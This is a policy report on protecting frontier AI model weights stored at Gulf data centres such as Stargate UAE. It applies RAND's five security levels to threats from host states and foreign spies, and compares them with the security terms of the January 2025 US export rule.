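# Which Security Level for Frontier Model Weights Hosted in the Gulf

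## The five security levels for model weights

US companies are building large AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, where the host governments control the land, the power supply and the law. Suppose an American developer installs a copy of its best model in Abu Dhabi to serve nearby customers. Eventually a US licensing official, the developer's head of security or a senator who opposes the deal will have to say how well that copy is protected. "Very strong" will mean something different to each of them, so they need a common scale.

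The developer has shipped a file of model weights to Abu Dhabi. Weights are the numbers that a model learned in training, and for a frontier model, meaning one at or near the most capable level of its time, the file runs to terabytes. Most of the developer's spending goes into producing those numbers, through computing time, data and algorithmic work. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but puts the cost of running a finished model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief who has the weights needs only computers to run them on and the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the structure of the weights.

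A developer cannot recall or disable stolen weights, because they work without any contact with the developer. Its filters, usage logs and account bans all run on its own servers, so they have no effect on a copy the thief runs elsewhere. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that the thief can run the model, retrain it and profit from it with no research of their own. Nevo and colleagues count at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on a Meta language model in 2023 and on a model from the French company Mistral in 2024.

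### Attackers first, then levels

Nevo and colleagues, whose work the US research organisation RAND published in 2024, based their security scale on the capabilities of attackers. They interviewed 32 people, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. From those interviews and the published record, they sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is the protection a system needs against the class with the same number.

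| Level | Attacker class it should stop | People and time | Budget per operation | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; strong groups on low-priority targets |
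| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with cyber, human-intelligence and physical skills, one year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
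| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion | The handful of operations that the most capable states rank highest |

The figures for staff, time and money define each class, and the class names are only illustrations. OC3 includes both crime syndicates and insiders. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and skill than a syndicate but already has access, and RAND grouped the two because defending against either costs about the same. From OC4 upwards, attackers also have resources that only a state can supply, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications.

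A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers (most of them, at SL2 and SL4), while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them, which is a much weaker standard. The classes also describe single operations, and the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so an SL4 site is at greater risk than its label suggests if several governments want to steal its weights. For illustration, if a site defeats any one such operation with 95% probability and faces 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

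To decide which defences belong at which level, the RAND team listed 38 ways of getting at weights. Experts scored how feasible each one would be for each attacker class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), against an average technology company with SL1 defences. A defence against a given attack enters the scale at the lowest level whose attacker class scores above 1. For example, finding and using a single zero-day, a software flaw that the vendor does not yet know about, scores 1 for amateurs, 2 for opportunistic professionals and 4 for crime syndicates. Having a standing stock of zero-days scores 1, 1 and 2 for those classes, then 4 and 5 for the two state classes. Deliberate backdoors in the products that control access score 1 for every class up to OC3 and 2 for the classes above it, so defences against them start at SL4. RAND found eight attack routes that, like these backdoors, only states can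 use. The team used the scores as a starting point and adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts.

### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 add

The two lowest levels are competent ordinary practice. At SL1 a company uses modern cloud platforms, multifactor authentication and access logs. At SL2 it applies standard protections everywhere. It keeps weights only on servers, guards the data centre and hires outsiders to test its defences. SL2 has no particular measures against insiders, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks for a system at that level.

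Under SL3, the operator assumes that the attacker already has some unexpected access. It therefore keeps the weights on dedicated machines, where authorised staff can reach them only through a narrow software interface that makes copying hard. More than one person must approve sensitive steps. The operator runs an insider-threat programme, sweeps the premises for planted devices and hires an elite outside team to attack the system. It also implements NIST SP 800-171, the US rules for contractors who hold sensitive but unclassified government information. Two independent layers of security must protect the weights, so that they remain protected if one layer fails.

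At SL4 the operator no longer relies on software assurances and general-purpose hardware at the critical points. It uses confidential computing, meaning chip features that keep data encrypted or isolated from the machine's operator while the chip processes it. Hardware also limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Because the weights are so much larger than a text answer, a link can be fast enough to send answers but too slow to copy the weights in a practical time. If a hypothetical model's weights took up two terabytes and the link allowed one megabyte per second, a thief would have to monopolise it for about 23 days. RAND's interviewees disagreed sharply over whether rate limits work without hurting legitimate use. SL4 also requires a ban on personal devices near the machines, the vetting of investors, a security team that can find zero-days itself, and four independent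 layers of security.

SL5 calls for a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, formal verification of key hardware, and suppliers that are either in-house or extremely reliable. Protection has to match what the US government requires for Top Secret material in its compartmented intelligence programmes, and the number of independent layers rises to eight. Production use is the one exception to complete isolation, because a model that answers customers needs some connection to them. For this case, RAND wanted new hardware, a sealed device that holds the weights and lets out only answers. The copy in Abu Dhabi exists to answer customers, so it falls under this exception, for which nobody had a solution.

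RAND wrote in 2024 that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that a developer would probably need help from the national-security community to get there. Nevo and colleagues guessed that the missing measures might take, for example, five years to develop and deploy, and they were unsure that anyone would start without being prompted. In a later essay, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the report's lead author, judged the United States to be still years away from protecting its AI systems against the most capable states. He wrote that no existing facility could make full use of frontier models and also defend them against such operations. He proposed small government pilot sites for running models, not training them, followed by full-scale construction costing tens of billions of dollars. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since described an SL5 site built only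 for inference (running trained models). Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, want SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029, which roughly matches RAND's five-year guess.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but less on the higher levels, so the upper half of the scale is a compromise between their positions. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures were already enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on the low tens, and others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

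### What a level does and does not settle

The security levels describe what it would probably take to protect a model against a given kind of attacker. RAND states that they do not imply what security any model requires. Nevo and colleagues name the considerations that would decide that, including how capable the model is, whether its capabilities threaten national security, and whether comparable capabilities are already available elsewhere. The last consideration can eliminate the requirement entirely, since guarding one copy of a model's weights is pointless once the developer has published them.

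So two people can agree that the Abu Dhabi site is at SL3 and still disagree about whether the model belongs there. One may expect Chinese intelligence to make a serious attempt to steal it, while the other may think a rival lab will publish an equally good model within the year. Inspecting the site won't settle their dispute, because they disagree about the model and its attackers.

A security level describes the class of attacker a site can stop. Its checklist is RAND's estimate of the minimum measures that would achieve this, which RAND offers as guidance and explicitly not as a compliance standard. A site might reach SL3 by other means, or complete the checklist and still miss the level because of one forgotten backup copy of the weights. In most cases a thief needs only one open route, and extra spending on one kind of defence does not make up for a gap in another.

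### Placing other standards on the scale

Few people in the debate over Gulf data centres use RAND's levels. Export rules, contracts and company policies instead refer to other standards or describe particular controls. The RAND level of such a requirement is the number of the strongest attacker class it would probably stop if the operator did only what it demands. The result is always an estimate, and another reader may arrive at a level one higher or lower.

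Complying with FedRAMP High does not by itself make a site SL4, although RAND lists compliance at SL4 and at no lower level. FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services, and High is its strictest baseline, a set of controls for services that handle the most sensitive unclassified federal data.

FedRAMP High is one of roughly forty entries that SL4 adds to those in SL1 to SL3. Its inclusion means RAND thought a site could not easily reach SL4 without it, not that a site could get there with little else. A site with FedRAMP High alone would probably not stop OC4, an attacker with 100 people, a year, $10 million and a ready supply of zero-days. FedRAMP High is a general-purpose standard that does not require a hardware cap on what leaves the machines holding the weights, or encryption of the weights while in use. Nevo and colleagues also point to severe breaches at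 organisations that had spent heavily on security, including Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies.

It does better against OC3, since a strict and audited baseline should defeat most criminal groups with ten people and a million dollars. It may not stop insiders, because a general standard has no rule about who may read a file of weights or through what interface, and much of SL3's protection comes from that rule. A fair estimate is therefore SL3, or SL2 where many employees can access the weights directly. The true level could also be higher, since some of RAND's interviewees thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker. No finished official mapping exists to check the estimate against. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still listed FedRAMP High among the frameworks they planned to map to SL5 in a later revision.

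### What the scale leaves out

RAND's levels measure protection against theft and copying, not against destruction of the site. The 38 attack routes include "armed break-in" and "military takeover", but only as ways to reach the weights. An attacker who bombs the Abu Dhabi data centre or cuts its power steals nothing, so the site's level doesn't change. Thiergart and colleagues also aim to protect the model's integrity and availability, so "SL5" covers more in their draft than in RAND's report.

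The scale also excludes misuse through lawful access. A customer with a paid account who gets the model to help with a cyberattack has not breached any security level. But a customer who sends enough queries to build an imitation of the model counts as a thief, because RAND includes model extraction and distillation, two ways of doing this, among its attack routes.

A third omission is the theft of training methods. A model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, which is one reason RAND concentrated on weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since drawn up a separate five-step scale for such know-how.

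The levels also assume that a state attacker is a foreign service trying to steal the weights in secret. RAND warns that organisations will have a "significantly harder time" where the local intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations on their own soil. It does not say how many levels of protection they would lose. A developer could implement every measure on the SL4 list in Abu Dhabi and still fall short of SL4 if the attacker it worries about is the local government, which licenses the guards.

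## Stargate UAE: what a host state could do to weights stored on its soil

How much a government could do to weights on its territory depends on what it can reach at the site. The most important site in Abu Dhabi is Stargate UAE, a cluster of AI computers that will draw one gigawatt of electricity when complete, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, is building it. The partners announced in May 2025 that OpenAI and the US cloud company Oracle would operate it, with Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank also taking part. Reuters, in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, put the cost at $30 billion. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. A developer would therefore be prudent to treat G42 and the state as one party.

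The cluster is the first phase of the UAE-US AI Campus, which is planned for up to five gigawatts. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) presents the campus, with G42 leading a consortium of US partners. Press coverage often conflates the cluster with the campus, but Andrea Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (The National, 2026) separates them and describes everything beyond the first gigawatt as still only planned. OpenAI and Oracle's role as operators therefore covers one gigawatt, and who would run the other four is an open question.

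In the autumn of 2026, press reports still described the first 200 megawatts as due. Early in the year, the contractor ALEC had put up the buildings and was well into the mechanical and electrical work, according to Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*. Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026) reported that in May the UAE's ambassador in Washington said a first batch of chips had arrived and the 200 megawatts would come online "very soon". In June, Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026) gave the third quarter as the expected completion date. An industry forecast in Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط* later put the start in the fourth quarter, and Zanon wrote in late October that it was unclear how far the work had got.

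None of this coverage reports that OpenAI will keep a frontier model's weights at Stargate UAE, but it is reasonable to infer this from statements about the site's purpose, which suggest that it will run models for users. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the finished cluster could connect every UAE government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced AI models, and the ambassador said the campus could serve about half the world's population. A chip can answer a request only if the weights are in memory that it can reach, so if the site serves OpenAI's best model on its own hardware, it must hold at least one full copy, and probably many. Training would put more at risk, because the site would also hold unfinished versions of a model that no customer had yet seen, but no partner quoted in this coverage mentions training.

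### Who controls each layer

| Layer | Who controls it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Abu Dhabi and the UAE federal state | The site lies near Al Dhafra Air Base, which also hosts US troops (Reuters) |
| Building | Khazna Data Centres, a G42 unit, as developer; ALEC, which belongs to Dubai's state investment company, as contractor | Khaleej Times and Zawya |
| Power | State-backed utilities, which are also building a one-gigawatt gas plant at Al Dhafra for data centres | The National |
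| Guards | No public detail on the employer; the state licenses private guards and commands the police and army | Inference |
| Staff visas | UAE immigration authorities | Follows from sovereignty |
| Network links | Carriers that the UAE licenses, up to the border or the subsea cable | Inference |
| Servers | OpenAI and Oracle as operators; no public detail on who owns the machines | The partners' 2025 announcement |
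| Encryption keys | No public detail; OpenAI could hold them in the United States | Open |

This evidence suggests that the American companies run the servers and may hold the keys, while everything around the servers belongs to the host state, companies it owns, or people it admits and licenses.

Emirati officials regard that as normal. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the government's head of cyber security, said in November 2026 that data centres have to be "secured as sovereign assets", as Khaleej Times reported in *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). He extended the duty to substations, cable routes, subsea links and every vendor with remote access. Most of this would help protect OpenAI from outsiders. But an agency that protects the cable routes and checks the vendors will also learn details about them that would be just as useful for breaking in.

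### The host's means of access

RAND's 2024 report scores 38 classes of attack, which give a rough measure of each thing the host might do. Each score represents a range of probabilities that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company. A 1 means up to 20%, a 3 means 40% to 60%, and a 5 means more than 80%. For attacks on a particular defence, RAND assumed that the target has that defence. The scores also reflect whether the attacker would be willing to attack given the cost and risk, which matters a good deal for the violent options.

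The matches below are estimates. The levels follow RAND's threshold of a score above 1.

| What the host does | RAND's nearest attack class | Score for OC3 / OC4 / OC5 | Defences begin at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes or threatens staff | Bribes and cooperation; extortion | 4 / 4 / 5 | SL3 |
| Gets its own people hired | Candidate placement | 1 / 3 / 5 | SL4 |
| Orders a company to open up | Organizationally approved access | 2 / 3 / 5 | SL3 |
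| Builds a financial or legal hold over the company | Organizational leverage attacks | 1 / 3 / 5 | SL4 |
| Tampers with the building or with deliveries | Services and equipment the organization uses | 4 / 5 / 5 | SL2 |
| Gets to the running servers | Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 3 / 3 / 4 | SL3 |
| Defeats the chips' own protection | Penetration of physical hardware security | 1 / 2 / 3 | SL4 |
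| Raids the site | Armed break-in | 1 / 2 / 4 | SL4 |
| Occupies it with troops | Military takeover | 1 / 1 / 2 | SL5 |

The right-hand column gives the level at which defences against each attack start, which is lower than the level needed to stop a government. Defences against equipment tampering start at SL2 because even a lone professional has a 20% to 40% chance of succeeding. A state has a better than 80% chance against the same target, and SL2 measures alone would not stop it.

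Any attacker who can find out where an employee lives can attempt extortion. RAND adds that states can jail people and pressure their friends and relatives. A host state can do this to foreign technicians without sending anyone abroad, since it decides whether they may stay in the country. It also controls the airport. RAND describes states examining travellers' devices, often under the pretext of a security inspection, and scores this route (physical access to devices in other locations) 4 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. A recruited employee may not know who the recruiter is, since an agent can pose as a campaigner for openness or as a firm paying people to try out a product.

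The best protection is to have few people in Abu Dhabi whose access makes them worth recruiting. If engineers in the United States run the software remotely and local staff only replace failed parts, a coerced technician can't copy the weights through an administrator's account, but still has physical access to the hardware.

**Legal compulsion.** RAND has no category for a plain government order. The nearest is organizationally approved access, in which a company's leaders knowingly let an outsider in. RAND's example is Carnivore, a wiretapping tool that the FBI used with court authorization. An order to G42 would be close to a formality, given who controls the company, but G42 could give access only to the building. To get the weights, the state would have to order OpenAI or Oracle to hand them over, and both would probably resist and tell the US government.

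A slower method is to acquire influence over the company. RAND's organizational leverage class covers investments that look innocent at first and are later used to force access, so SL4 includes vetting investors. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) says that OpenAI has signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services, and that regional funds are reportedly discussing a part in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. A minority stake gives no right to see weights, and there is no sign that anyone has asked. Still, a developer that applied the SL4 list literally would have to examine the investor and the landlord together.

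**Tampering.** The best time to hide a device in a data centre is before the owner moves in. In the 1980s, US officials found that Soviet builders, working in the host state, had put listening devices into the structure of the new American embassy in Moscow. RAND's class for services and equipment includes wiring inside the walls, and it cites the 2013 breach of the US retailer Target, in which attackers got into the network through the air-conditioning system.

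At Stargate UAE, a state fund owns the contractor, the structures went up before the chips arrived, and the chips came in through Emirati customs. Any chance to tamper with the first 200 megawatts has therefore largely passed, and OpenAI can now only inspect. SL3's device sweeps, SL4's audit of the source code of any hardware in use, and SL5's supplier limits would help, but none of them gives a tenant control over how someone else constructs the building.

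**Direct access to running servers.** Cleaning, fire inspection and cooling maintenance all bring people into the server room, and RAND notes that an attacker can use any service with access, even one unrelated to the sensitive system. In one of its cases, attackers posing as night janitors put keystroke recorders on computers at a Japanese bank's London office. SL3 requires the data centre to be guarded or locked at all times, and SL4 requires every entry to be logged. These measures, like SL5's supervised access, assume that the guards answer to the weights' owner. If G42 or a local firm employs the guards, a tenant can also hire its own, but under local law the tenant's guards could not keep out the police.

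On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. RAND cites the case under military takeover, which it scores 1 for every attacker class except OC5, which gets a 2. The scores are low mostly because attackers are expected to be reluctant. RAND says the operation itself is "not too difficult" for a state, and that the obstacles are enormous cost and likely retaliation. A foreign army would have to start a war to reach Abu Dhabi. The UAE would only have to send soldiers to a site on its own territory, so its costs would be much lower, and the risk of retaliation would depend on politics.

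### What encryption protects, and until when

A host state that got into the machine room would still find the data encrypted. Three techniques matter here, each covering a gap left by the one before.

Encryption at rest stores the weights on disk in scrambled form, which only a machine with the right key can read. This protects them if someone steals drives from a lorry, a storeroom or a switched-off server. It doesn't protect them while the model runs, because chips can't do arithmetic on scrambled numbers at a practical speed, so the server has to decrypt the weights to answer any request.

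OpenAI could keep the key in the United States and send it to a server in Abu Dhabi only when the server starts up. Local staff would then have no key to hand over, even if ordered to. If OpenAI heard of trouble, it could stop sending keys, and any machine that lost power after that would be useless to a thief. But a machine that has already received the key keeps it while the power is on, and whoever controls the building can keep the power on.

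Confidential computing is meant to protect that running machine by encrypting its memory and shutting out its administrator. Before releasing the key, the developer's key service requires proof that the chip is genuine and runs the approved software. This check, called remote attestation, uses a digital signature that depends on secrets inside the chip. Combined with remote keys, confidential computing should stop a technician who has an administrator's password but doesn't tamper with the circuit boards.

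RAND's SL4 list asks for confidential computing only "when available". In 2025, two academic teams showed that its protection depends heavily on keeping attackers away from the hardware.

Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham published Battering RAM, an attack that uses a small, cheap device between a server's processor and its memory to get past the memory protection in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing products. A group that included researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue then published TEE.fail (a trusted execution environment, or TEE, is the protected area that confidential computing creates). Using equipment that cost under $1,000, they attacked a newer generation of memory and recovered the secret keys behind attestation. An attacker with such a key can forge an attestation. A key service in the United States could then send the key for the weights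 to an unprotected machine and record a successful check. TEE.fail also reports consequences for Nvidia's confidential-computing chips, because their security partly rests on attestation by the main processor.

Intel and AMD have responded that their products don't guarantee protection against physical attacks of this kind. That is reasonable for most customers, who rent machines from a large cloud company and worry about its software or about other tenants, but it is less reassuring for a customer who fears whoever controls the building.

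Both teams attacked machines under their own control, and neither took a frontier model from a working cluster. An intruder would need undetected time at the right servers, so cameras, locked racks and guards still provide important protection. Even so, the results cast doubt on RAND's scores for attacks on memory encryption. RAND gave the penetration of hardware security a 1 for crime syndicates (OC3) and a 2 for standard state operations, and thought that probably only large organizations would develop the skill. It was writing mainly about dedicated security chips and smartcards, but two university teams have now defeated memory encryption on ordinary servers with small budgets. A fair estimate would raise the OC3 score to at least 2 for attackers who can get at the machine. Under RAND's own rule, defences against the attack would then start at SL3, one level lower than before.

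This changes what confidential computing can do for a site like Stargate UAE. The technology appealed to developers because they would not have to trust the site's owner. That guarantee holds only if nobody tampers with the machines, and in Abu Dhabi the host controls the building, the guards and the police that would have to prevent tampering. A developer could reduce this risk with its own locked cages, its own staff inside them and enclosures that erase the keys when someone opens them. The host could still overcome all these physical measures, but the encryption would force it to do so openly.

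### The host as thief, and theft by someone else

People who call the Gulf unsafe for model weights often merge the fear that the UAE itself will take the weights with the fear that a third state, usually China, will find them easier to steal in Abu Dhabi than in Texas.

The second fear, that China would benefit, is older in the public debate. In late 2024, before Stargate UAE was announced, the newsletter Transformer asked specialists about American companies building abroad. Yusuf Mahmood, a research fellow at RAND, expected it to be "significantly harder to adequately secure model weights" there. Konstantin Pilz, then a semiconductor researcher at the Special Competitive Studies Project, said it would be "a lot easier" for China to steal models trained abroad, partly because the United States has less intelligence capacity on foreign soil to investigate and prevent a theft. Pilz also worried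 that a Gulf state could help China without any theft, by selling it computing time or by training a model and sending it over.

Both men were giving general judgments to a reporter two years ago, and neither quantified the difference or described an incident. Pilz's reason is sound, though. The FBI can investigate a suspicious contractor at a data centre in the United States, but in Abu Dhabi it would have to ask the UAE government. The UAE has since agreed to cut AI ties with China in return for American chips, as Reuters reports. That bears directly on Pilz's worry that the host might help China, but it does much less to stop a Chinese intelligence service from secretly recruiting a technician.

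Defending the weights against a Chinese operation also differs from defending them against the host. The host can help stop a Chinese operation with its police, border controls and counter-intelligence, and the more it knows about the site, the more it can help. But that knowledge would also help the host take the weights itself, so a developer guarding against the host wants remote keys, few local staff and its own locks. Some measures can both strengthen and weaken security. If Emirati security officers vet every vendor and hold a master key to the building, a Chinese agent will find the site harder to enter, unless the agent recruits one of those officers, in which case it will be easier.

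On RAND's scale, China is an OC5 attacker wherever the weights are, provided it gives the operation top priority. Hosting them in Abu Dhabi then mainly affects the odds of theft. The UAE would probably count as OC4 if it attacked a site in another country, since that class covers many foreign intelligence agencies. It has paid for hacking skill. In 2021 the US Justice Department settled criminal charges against three former American intelligence and military personnel who, as managers at an Emirati company, had worked on hacking operations that benefited the UAE government. On its own soil, the UAE also has means that a foreign service can't buy, such as visas, police powers and a landlord under its control. RAND's single scale has no level for a site that stops most foreign services but not its host.

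### Would the UAE risk it?

The usual reply to the fear that the UAE would steal model weights is that it would be foolish to try. Nearly all advanced AI chips come from American companies, so Washington can cut off the supply. According to Zanon, the UAE can get them without individual licences only until about April 2027. A gigawatt of power is of little use without chips. The ambassador told his American audience in May that his country was "all in on American tech" and was not hedging, and he put its investment commitments at $1.4 trillion over the next decade. He had an interest in saying so, but the UAE is spending on buildings and power plants at home, and much of that money would be wasted without American hardware.

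Let *B* be what the host would gain from a stolen model, *L* what it would lose if Washington punished the theft, *p* the chance that someone discovers the theft, and *q* the chance that Washington then punishes it. Theft benefits the host only if *B* is greater than *p × q × L*. If the loss were twenty times the gain, for example, the host would be deterred as long as the combined chance of discovery and punishment stayed above 5%.

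*B* is probably modest. The UAE will already be able to buy answers from the same model, so a stolen copy would only let it avoid OpenAI's filters and logs and keep using the model if it were later cut off. The copy would also become outdated quickly as newer models came out. *L* is plainly large. The weak points are *p* and *q*. Physical attacks like those the academic teams demonstrated might leave the developer with records that look normal, and a thief who ran the model only inside a government building would give few outward signs. *q* is weak because American companies have billions invested in the Gulf and Gulf funds have money in American AI companies, and each of these investments gives Washington another reason to settle the matter quietly.

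Within those limits, the argument is a good one for peacetime. Fear of retaliation makes an open seizure very unlikely, but RAND's low score for military takeover already includes that fear, so treating it as a further safeguard would count it twice. The argument does not apply to China, which does not depend on chips in Abu Dhabi, or to a technician who sells access for money. At most, the UAE has a motive to catch them.

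Deterrence is also weakest when a developer would need it most, because it depends on the UAE having something to lose. If Washington stopped the chip supply, over China or for any other reason, it would have used up its main punishment while the weights were still on servers in Abu Dhabi. *B* would also rise, since the UAE could no longer count on buying access. OpenAI would need to have erased the weights before Washington announced the decision, over network links that the UAE can cut.

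## The January 2025 US export rule that set security terms for foreign sites

In January 2025, four months before the partners announced Stargate UAE, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS is the Commerce Department office that licenses sensitive exports. The rule set the security terms a foreign data centre would have to meet before an American company could keep a frontier model's weights there. According to the law firm Steptoe, it would have imposed the first US export controls on model weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, but its security terms are specific enough to compare with RAND's levels clause by clause.

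### Which weights the rule covered

BIS created an export category, 4E091, for the weights of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more arithmetic operations. It used the amount of computation as a stand-in for capability and conceded that better measures might appear. BIS thought controlling weaker models would achieve nothing because they were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources.

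Developers had to count the operations used in all training, including later fine-tuning, but not in collecting data. In BIS's worked example, a simple layer with *N* weights needs 2*N* operations to process one training example and 4*N* more to learn from it, so *D* examples take 6*ND*. By that formula, a hypothetical language model with a trillion weights would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens of training text. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data generated by a single model, the developer also had to count the operations spent generating that data. If that model's weights were unpublished too, the operations spent training it also counted.

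BIS exempted published weights because it judged that open models did more good than harm for the time being, and it knew of none above the rule's training-compute threshold. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computing than a developer using published methods would need to match the best open model. The effective threshold would therefore have risen whenever someone published a stronger model.

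The category also covered models trained abroad on chips subject to US export rules, so it would have included a large enough model that G42 trained in Abu Dhabi on Nvidia hardware.

### Where the Gulf states stood

BIS required a licence to send these weights to any country, then made exceptions for some countries and companies. Lawyers soon described the country groups as tiers, and the law firm Perkins Coie used the labels "Tier 1" and "Tier 2". The top tier was the United States and 18 others, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. BIS chose places whose governments worked to stop advanced technology from leaking and whose companies would probably use AI in ways that served shared interests. The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were in the middle tier with most of the world, including Israel, India and Switzerland.

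The rule gave each middle-tier country a quota of computing power for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. BIS could double the quota if the country's government gave security assurances. A data centre operator that wanted to build on the scale of Stargate UAE would have needed the Commerce Department to approve it in advance as a validated end user. BIS offered universal approval to companies based in top-tier countries and national approval to companies based elsewhere, such as G42.

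| In the UAE | American company such as Oracle | Emirati company such as G42 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval as a validated end user | Universal: one approval for all eligible countries | National: a separate approval for each country, with possible extra conditions |
| Limit on chips | 7% of the company's total AI computing power | A fixed quota, rising to the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s in 2027 |
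| Storing 4E091 weights | No licence needed if the site met the security terms | Licence needed, and BIS would presume denial |
| Training a 4E091 model | Only with BIS permission | Only with BIS permission |
| Reporting customers to BIS | Not routinely | Twice a year |
| Security terms for approval | The same | The same |

BIS set the national quotas to keep a company's cluster about 12 months behind the size needed to train the most advanced models. An approved American company could run a controlled model for customers in Abu Dhabi and fine-tune it there using up to a quarter of the original training operations, but it needed permission to do the original training there.

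### Who could hold the weights

An American company could store controlled weights in the UAE under a licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. The company receiving the weights, or its ultimate parent, had to be headquartered in a top-tier country. The site had to meet paragraphs 14 (baseline security), 15 (AI-specific measures) and 18 (staff) of the security guidelines for validated end users, even if it was not one itself.

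The guidelines also had their own test for where a validated end user could keep weights. A middle-tier site qualified if a top-tier company "owned or operated" it. G42 is building Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle are its announced operators. On a plain reading of "or", the site would have qualified even if G42 owned the whole building, because American companies would run it. If G42 had also owned the chips, both G42 and the operator would have needed approval as validated end users.

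The rule treated American and Gulf companies differently based on where they were headquartered, but it did not require American ownership of the land, the building or the power supply. An identical site run by G42 alone would have needed a licence that BIS expected to refuse, however good its security was.

### What the site had to do

Paragraph 14 required compliance with FedRAMP High, plus nine further controls from the federal catalogue behind that baseline. These included round-the-clock guards, a security operations centre and tests in which hired intruders try to enter the building. Every year, an outside assessor recognised by FedRAMP, which had already certified a cloud service at the High level, had to attest compliance. The site also had to meet three sections of the Pentagon's construction manual for SCIFs, the rooms accredited for secret intelligence. It could have no windows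 in the server area, and it needed either roving guards or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. BIS did not require SCIF accreditation for the site as a whole.

Under paragraph 15, the operator had to follow all the practices in *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, a guidance sheet from the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the related recommendations of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Both agencies had written these as advice, and BIS would have made them binding. Paragraph 15 also set three rules for the weights.

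The operator had to keep the weights on machines that no other organisation used. It also had to cap the rate at which each interface to the weights could send data at the rate that interface needed. If someone could still extract the weights within six months under that cap, the interface had to be narrow and reviewed, such as a service that accepts questions and returns answers.

Extracting two terabytes of model weights over six months means sending about 127 kilobytes per second, or very roughly 32,000 tokens of text per second. A site serving a whole region would probably send far more than that, so its main customer interface would have had to be narrow. The clause limited how people could access the weights, but it did not make extracting them slow.

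Paragraph 18 required a vetting plan for everyone with access to the site or its systems, and an insider-threat programme based on CISA guidance. BIS waived the further licence normally needed for foreign employees to handle the weights if they were permanent staff of a top-tier company. An Indian engineer on Oracle's permanent staff in Abu Dhabi, for example, could have worked on the weights after ordinary vetting.

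A site that became a validated end user in order to get chips had several more duties. It had to:

- show that it did not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies based in embargoed countries, or on equipment that US telecoms regulators had listed as a security risk;
- keep a documented chain of custody for chips in transit, inspect them on arrival and report theft or tampering within 30 days;
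- report investors from embargoed countries, apart from very small holdings;
- report its chips to BIS twice a year, keep records for five years and admit BIS inspectors.

The supply-chain terms covered computing equipment and its shipment, but not the contractors who built the facility. This omission matters in Abu Dhabi because a state-owned company built the first phase.

BIS gave sites until 15 January 2026 to meet the security terms in paragraphs 14, 15 and 18, eight months after companies had to comply with the rest of the rule. During those months, an American company could have moved controlled weights to the Gulf without yet having to meet those terms.

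### Placing the terms on RAND's scale

BIS did not mention RAND's levels, so the entries in this table are estimates, which assume that the operator did only what BIS required.

| Requirement | Where similar measures sit on RAND's lists | Strongest class it would probably stop |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP High, nine extra controls and a yearly outside assessment | SL4, though the baseline does not make a site SL4 by itself | OC3, less reliably where the attacker is an insider |
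| NSA and CISA practices | Mostly SL2 and SL3 | OC2 |
| Dedicated machines and a narrow interface | SL3 | OC3 |
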